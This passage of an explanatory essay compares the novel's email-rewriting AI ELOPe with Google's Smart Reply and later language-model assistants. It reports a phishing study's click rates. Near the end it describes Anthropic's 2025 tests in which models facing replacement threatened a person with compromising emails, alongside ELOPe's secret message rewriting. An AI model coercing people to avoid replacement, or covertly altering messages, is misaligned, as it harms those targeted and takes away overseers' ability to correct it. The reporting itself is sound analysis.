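He also wrote that the method works only for some technologies, that he had used it only for computing, and that he could not have predicted Wikipedia with it. Some trends run into hard limits, as the settlement of new land did in the nineteenth century. Others provoke a reaction that ends them. Someone who projected the growth of horse traffic in the 1890s would have concluded that New York would soon be buried in manure, but cars replaced horses before that could happen. He did not think computing was near a limit, because he had been reading since the mid-1980s that chips could hardly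 get smaller, and engineers had always found a way round the problem.

Even a good forecast of human-level AI would not explain how ELOPe could turn into one. Hertling came closest to admitting this kind of difficulty in a later 2013 post about the sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse*, in which simple computer viruses evolve into intelligent beings that trade and form a society. He called this the book's biggest leap. He thought such evolution was inevitable eventually, but "probably not reasonable that it could happen so quickly". He made no similar concession about the speed of ELOPe's transformation.

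## How Smart Reply and later AI systems compare with ELOPe

In his list of the novel's technology, Hertling labelled only ELOPe's basic skill, "language optimization based on recommendation engines", as "Made Up". A recommendation engine uses the choices of similar people to predict what someone will like, as Netflix does with films. ELOPe applies the idea to wording. Hertling thought such a program was possible but not "a straightforward extrapolation" from existing software.

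### Why outcomes were the hard part

He relied on a blog post by Jacob Perkins, chief technology officer of Weotta, for the details. Perkins divided ELOPe's skill into topic analysis, outcome analysis and language generation. Topic analysis and language generation were difficult, but programmers could already use software libraries to help with them. Outcome analysis, or learning which wording had worked, was much harder.

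Perkins compared ELOPe to "next-generation sentiment analysis". Ordinary sentiment analysis sorts text into positive and negative. ELOPe would have to find the email chains on a given topic that produced the best responses, then identify the language they had in common. Perkins could think of only one way to do this with decent accuracy, which was to have people verify massive amounts of training data. He called this technically feasible but very expensive.

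People would have to check because a reply can look like a success even when the request fails. For example, a manager might answer a request for three servers with "Fine, go ahead" and then never sign the order. Only someone who knew what happened after the reply could mark it as a failure.

Even with accurate records, ELOPe would have a problem that Perkins does not raise in the passage Hertling quotes. Requests that mention revenue may succeed because they come from teams whose products make money, and the manager would have approved them anyway. In that case, adding a sentence about revenue to a weak request would not help. To test whether the wording matters, ELOPe would have to try different wordings on similar requests and compare the results, as advertisers do.

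What "really pushes the bounds of plausibility", Perkins wrote, is that one language model could not serve everybody, because people have different preferences and biases. He proposed grouping people who respond alike on a given topic and building a separate model for each group. The number of models is then:

models needed = N topics × M groups per topic (on average)

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the work grows. If ELOPe had 200 topics and 50 groups for each, it would need 200 × 50 = 10,000 models. If a person had to check 1,000 email chains for each model, at a minute per chain, the checking would take 10 million minutes, or about 80 years of full-time work for one person.

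Perkins pointed out that this arithmetic explains a major plot point, ELOPe's need for enormous computing power. Extra servers would let Avogadro train 10,000 models, but the program would also need data on which old emails had worked, and more servers could not provide that.

### "Google announces ELOPe"

Hertling saw a partial match in Smart Reply, which Google had just launched in November 2015, the year in which he had set the novel. He linked to the news in a post titled "Google announces ELOPe", though he wrote in the post that the feature was "not exactly ELOPe" but "definitely getting closer all the time". A reader commented that Google only had to give it the emails stored at the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah, "and we're pretty much there!"

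Smart Reply reached the main Gmail app in May 2017. On Abouzeid's Product Hunt page *Smart Reply in Gmail*, a reader called Pablo also connected it to the novel, joking that "Avogadro Corp, I mean Google" might end up creating ELOPe.

Hertling did not say in his post what Smart Reply still lacked, so the detailed comparison that follows is not his. Google already handled an enormous amount of email, and its engineers had built Smart Reply for a different purpose, though the reader's joke about the NSA suggests that Smart Reply needed more email.

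### How Smart Reply chooses a reply

Even short replies had seemed ambitious to Greg Corrado, a Google researcher. In Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), he recalled that Bálint Miklós, a colleague on the Gmail team, had asked him some months earlier whether software could compose them. Corrado thought it sounded too much like passing the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation.

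The first version of Smart Reply worked only in Inbox by Gmail, a separate Google app for reading Gmail messages. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes that version's design in detail.

When an email arrived, a small neural network estimated the probability that the user would answer it from a phone. It used the words of the message and facts such as whether the sender was in the user's address book and whether the user had replied to that person before. This step filtered out newsletters, automatic updates and messages that needed a long or sensitive answer. Smart Reply offered suggestions for only about 11 per cent of messages.

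For those messages, a larger network reads the email and scores possible replies. To keep out bad grammar and offensive remarks, the program considers only replies from an approved set. Google built this set from sentences that many users had written, sorted them by meaning, and had people check the sorting. If o is the incoming message, r is a reply and R is the approved set, the program looks for:

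best reply = the r in R with the highest P(r | o)

P(r | o) is the probability that someone who received message o would answer with r. The engineers trained the network to give higher probabilities to the replies people had sent. In a test on messages whose real reply was in the approved set, the network ranked that reply among its top ten 48 per cent of the time. Ranking replies by how common they were put the real reply in the top ten 32 per cent of the time.

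An early prototype of Smart Reply suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything. Corrado's team found that it was working as trained, because people often send those words. They adjusted the scores to favour replies that suited the message over replies that were common in general.

The program then chooses up to three suggestions with different meanings. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nearly all the best-scoring replies were versions of yes. Smart Reply kept "Sure, I'll be there" and "Yes, I can", then searched for a refusal and added "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". Kannan and colleagues wanted users to have a real choice, and people clicked about 7.5 per cent less often when the team turned off this whole selection step. ELOPe would have had no reason to offer such a choice when helping someone get a yes.

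The user makes the final decision, because tapping a suggestion only opens a draft, which the user can edit, send or abandon. Paul Lambert, the product manager, told readers on Product Hunt that people often assumed a tap would send the reply immediately. One reader answered that the design gave that impression.

### How many people used it, and what it cost to run

In March 2016, Kourim (2016) reported in *Smart Reply comes to Inbox by Gmail on the web* that 10 per cent of mobile replies used the feature. By May 2017, Strope and Kurzweil (2017) put the figure at about 12 per cent in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*. Both figures cover only replies sent from the Inbox app on a phone, not all Gmail messages, and they include suggestions that users edited before sending. Even in that limited setting, a tenth of replies is a lot for a feature less than five months old.

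Ray Kurzweil coauthored the second of those reports. The subtitle of Hertling's novel plays on the title of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. By 2017 Kurzweil was an engineering director at Google, helping to bring the nearest real equivalent of ELOPe to Gmail.

Google's engineers also faced a milder form of the problem that starts the plot. Smart Reply had to process hundreds of millions of messages a day without delaying email, and the network that scored replies needed a lot of computing. The filter kept most messages away from that network, and a faster search method let it score only some of the approved replies. For the 2017 version, Google replaced the word-by-word network with one that compares whole messages and replies more directly, which takes much less computing. David and Mike try to make ELOPe more efficient and fail, but Google's team succeeded and did not have to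 deceive anyone to get servers.

### Predicting a reply or changing someone's mind

Smart Reply and ELOPe both produce text for emails, but they are looking for different things. Smart Reply looks for the answer that a person would probably send. ELOPe's task, written in the same way, would be:

best wording = the w with the highest P(recipient does what the sender wants | w, recipient)

A program needs different data to learn this. Google could train Smart Reply on pairs of messages and replies, which every email account contains. ELOPe would also need a record of what each recipient did afterwards, which is what Perkins thought would be so expensive.

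Smart Reply did learn from one kind of result. Miklós (2015), in a launch post also called *Computer, respond to this email*, told users that the suggestions they chose or ignored would help improve later ones. But a click shows only that the sender liked a suggestion, not whether the recipient agreed to anything.

Google also removed much of the information that ELOPe depends on. Before training, its software replaced personal names and unusual words with generic markers and cut greetings and sign-offs. The engineers could not read individual emails, and the approved replies came from sentences common to many users. These measures protected privacy, but they left Smart Reply little chance of learning, even from the NSA's archive, that a particular manager responds well to talk of revenue.

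Hertling was right that Smart Reply was not exactly ELOPe, but it was "getting closer" only in its writing. In Perkins's terms, Google had made progress on recognising what a message was about and producing a suitable answer, but had not attempted the kind of outcome analysis ELOPe would need.

### What later systems added

Google moved closer to ELOPe's original form in 2018 with Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types. Wu (2018) explained in *Smart Compose* that the feature also works on new emails, whereas Smart Reply can only answer messages that have already arrived. This matters because ELOPe's users are usually asking for something.

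Assistants based on large language models can now write whole messages. Angus (2026), in *'Just looping you in'*, describes people increasingly handing their email to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. In 2025, Google announced suggested replies for Gmail that draw on the user's earlier emails and files and imitate the user's usual tone. These replies are personalised mainly to the sender, whereas ELOPe analyses the recipient.

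The table compares these systems with the program in the novel.

| System | Writes text | Tailors it to the recipient | Optimises for what the recipient does | Acts unasked to protect itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELOPe as designed | Suggests wording | Yes | Yes | No |
| ELOPe after David's change | Writes and alters messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smart Reply, 2015–2017 | Offers short approved replies | Hardly | No | No |
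| Language-model assistants and agents, 2026 | Write messages of any length | If they have information about the recipient | If someone sets them up to do so | In staged tests |

When an AI system writes more of a message, the user's role also changes. According to *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), an earlier experiment by Fu and colleagues compared suggestions for single sentences with suggestions for entire emails. People given entire emails became editors and finished faster, while those given sentences felt more in control and wrote more original content. In both cases the user still sees the text, whereas ELOPe rewrites messages secretly. But someone who skims a finished draft is less likely to notice an unwanted change than someone composing each sentence.

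### One model instead of ten thousand

Large language models have removed the reason for Perkins's strongest doubt about ELOPe. He assumed that different recipients and topics would need separate models, but a modern language model can take a description of both as part of its input. A user can paste in a manager's last thirty replies, explain the request, and ask for a version that this manager is likely to approve. The same model works for another manager if the user pastes in that manager's replies instead.

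A single model replaces the 10,000 in the earlier example, and the differences between people now appear in its input text. It can also apply what it has learned about persuasion in one setting to another, whereas each of Perkins's models would have learned mostly from its own small set of examples. Corrado came close to this idea in 2015 when he wrote that a learned system "implicitly captures diverse situations, writing styles, and tones", although he was comparing it with handwritten rules.

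For outcome analysis, a language model can use general knowledge and the pasted replies to guess what will persuade a manager. The guess may be wrong because, as Perkins worried, the replies may not show what the manager did or whether the wording made any difference.

The problem is easier where computers already record the result. The investor Tunguz, writing when Google still called its Gmail assistant Duet, described software for sales teams that finds and researches possible customers. It looks for something in common, such as a university or favourite sports team, then writes and sends an email and tracks it for follow-up. This is close to ELOPe's design, with a customer in place of a manager. A company that also records who replies or buys has outcome data without paying anyone to check old messages. Tunguz did not say whether the software learned from these results or give figures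 for how well it worked.

### Can a program write emails that change what people do?

One experiment measured something close to what ELOPe does, although its emails were meant to deceive. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested four ways of writing phishing emails on 112 people and counted who clicked the link. One group received generic phishing emails, and another received emails written by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2023. A third received emails that people had written using the V-Triad, a set of rules for exploiting common mental shortcuts. The last group received emails made by combining GPT-4 with the V-Triad.

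| How the email was written | Share of people who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 19–28% |
| GPT-4 | 30–44% |
| People using the V-Triad | 69–79% |
| GPT-4 and the V-Triad | 43–81% |

GPT-4's emails did better than the generic ones but much worse than those people wrote using the rules. The range for the combined method is too wide to show whether adding the model helped or hurt. If the groups were about equal, each had only 28 people, so one click would change a group's rate by more than three percentage points.

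The participants also explained why they had or had not clicked, and their explanations often contradicted one another. That fits Perkins's view that no single approach works on everybody.

These results support the modest beginning of Hertling's story, in which wording affects what people do and software can supply some of that wording, but not the extraordinary success of ELOPe's pilot test. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what 2026 models could achieve. Clicking a link also takes only a second and has no obvious downside at the time, whereas an executive who gives up servers has to explain where they went.

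### Acting without being asked

Software has also begun to send emails on its own initiative. In February 2026, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin received an email asking about one of his papers, with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that it came from a system built at Stanford, which had a memory and web access and had contacted researchers on its own. Smart Reply could not do this, because it needs an incoming email and then a tap from the user. But the Stanford system was asking a question, not trying to keep itself running as ELOPe does.

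Tests that Anthropic published in 2025 come closer to the novel. Its researchers gave language models from several companies access to email at a fictional company, where the models could read that someone planned to replace them. In some runs, a model used compromising information from the emails to threaten that person. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the tests show that models can behave like this, but not how often they would in a real office.

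They do make ELOPe's scheme to get Mike out of the way more believable, because the models identified a threat and acted on it using only an email account.

However, the models gained their ability to plan in a different way from ELOPe. Anthropic and its competitors set out to build models with broad abilities, then connected them to email, among many other things. Smart Reply was a narrow email tool like the one David built, and it kept suggesting short replies even while handling hundreds of millions of messages a day.
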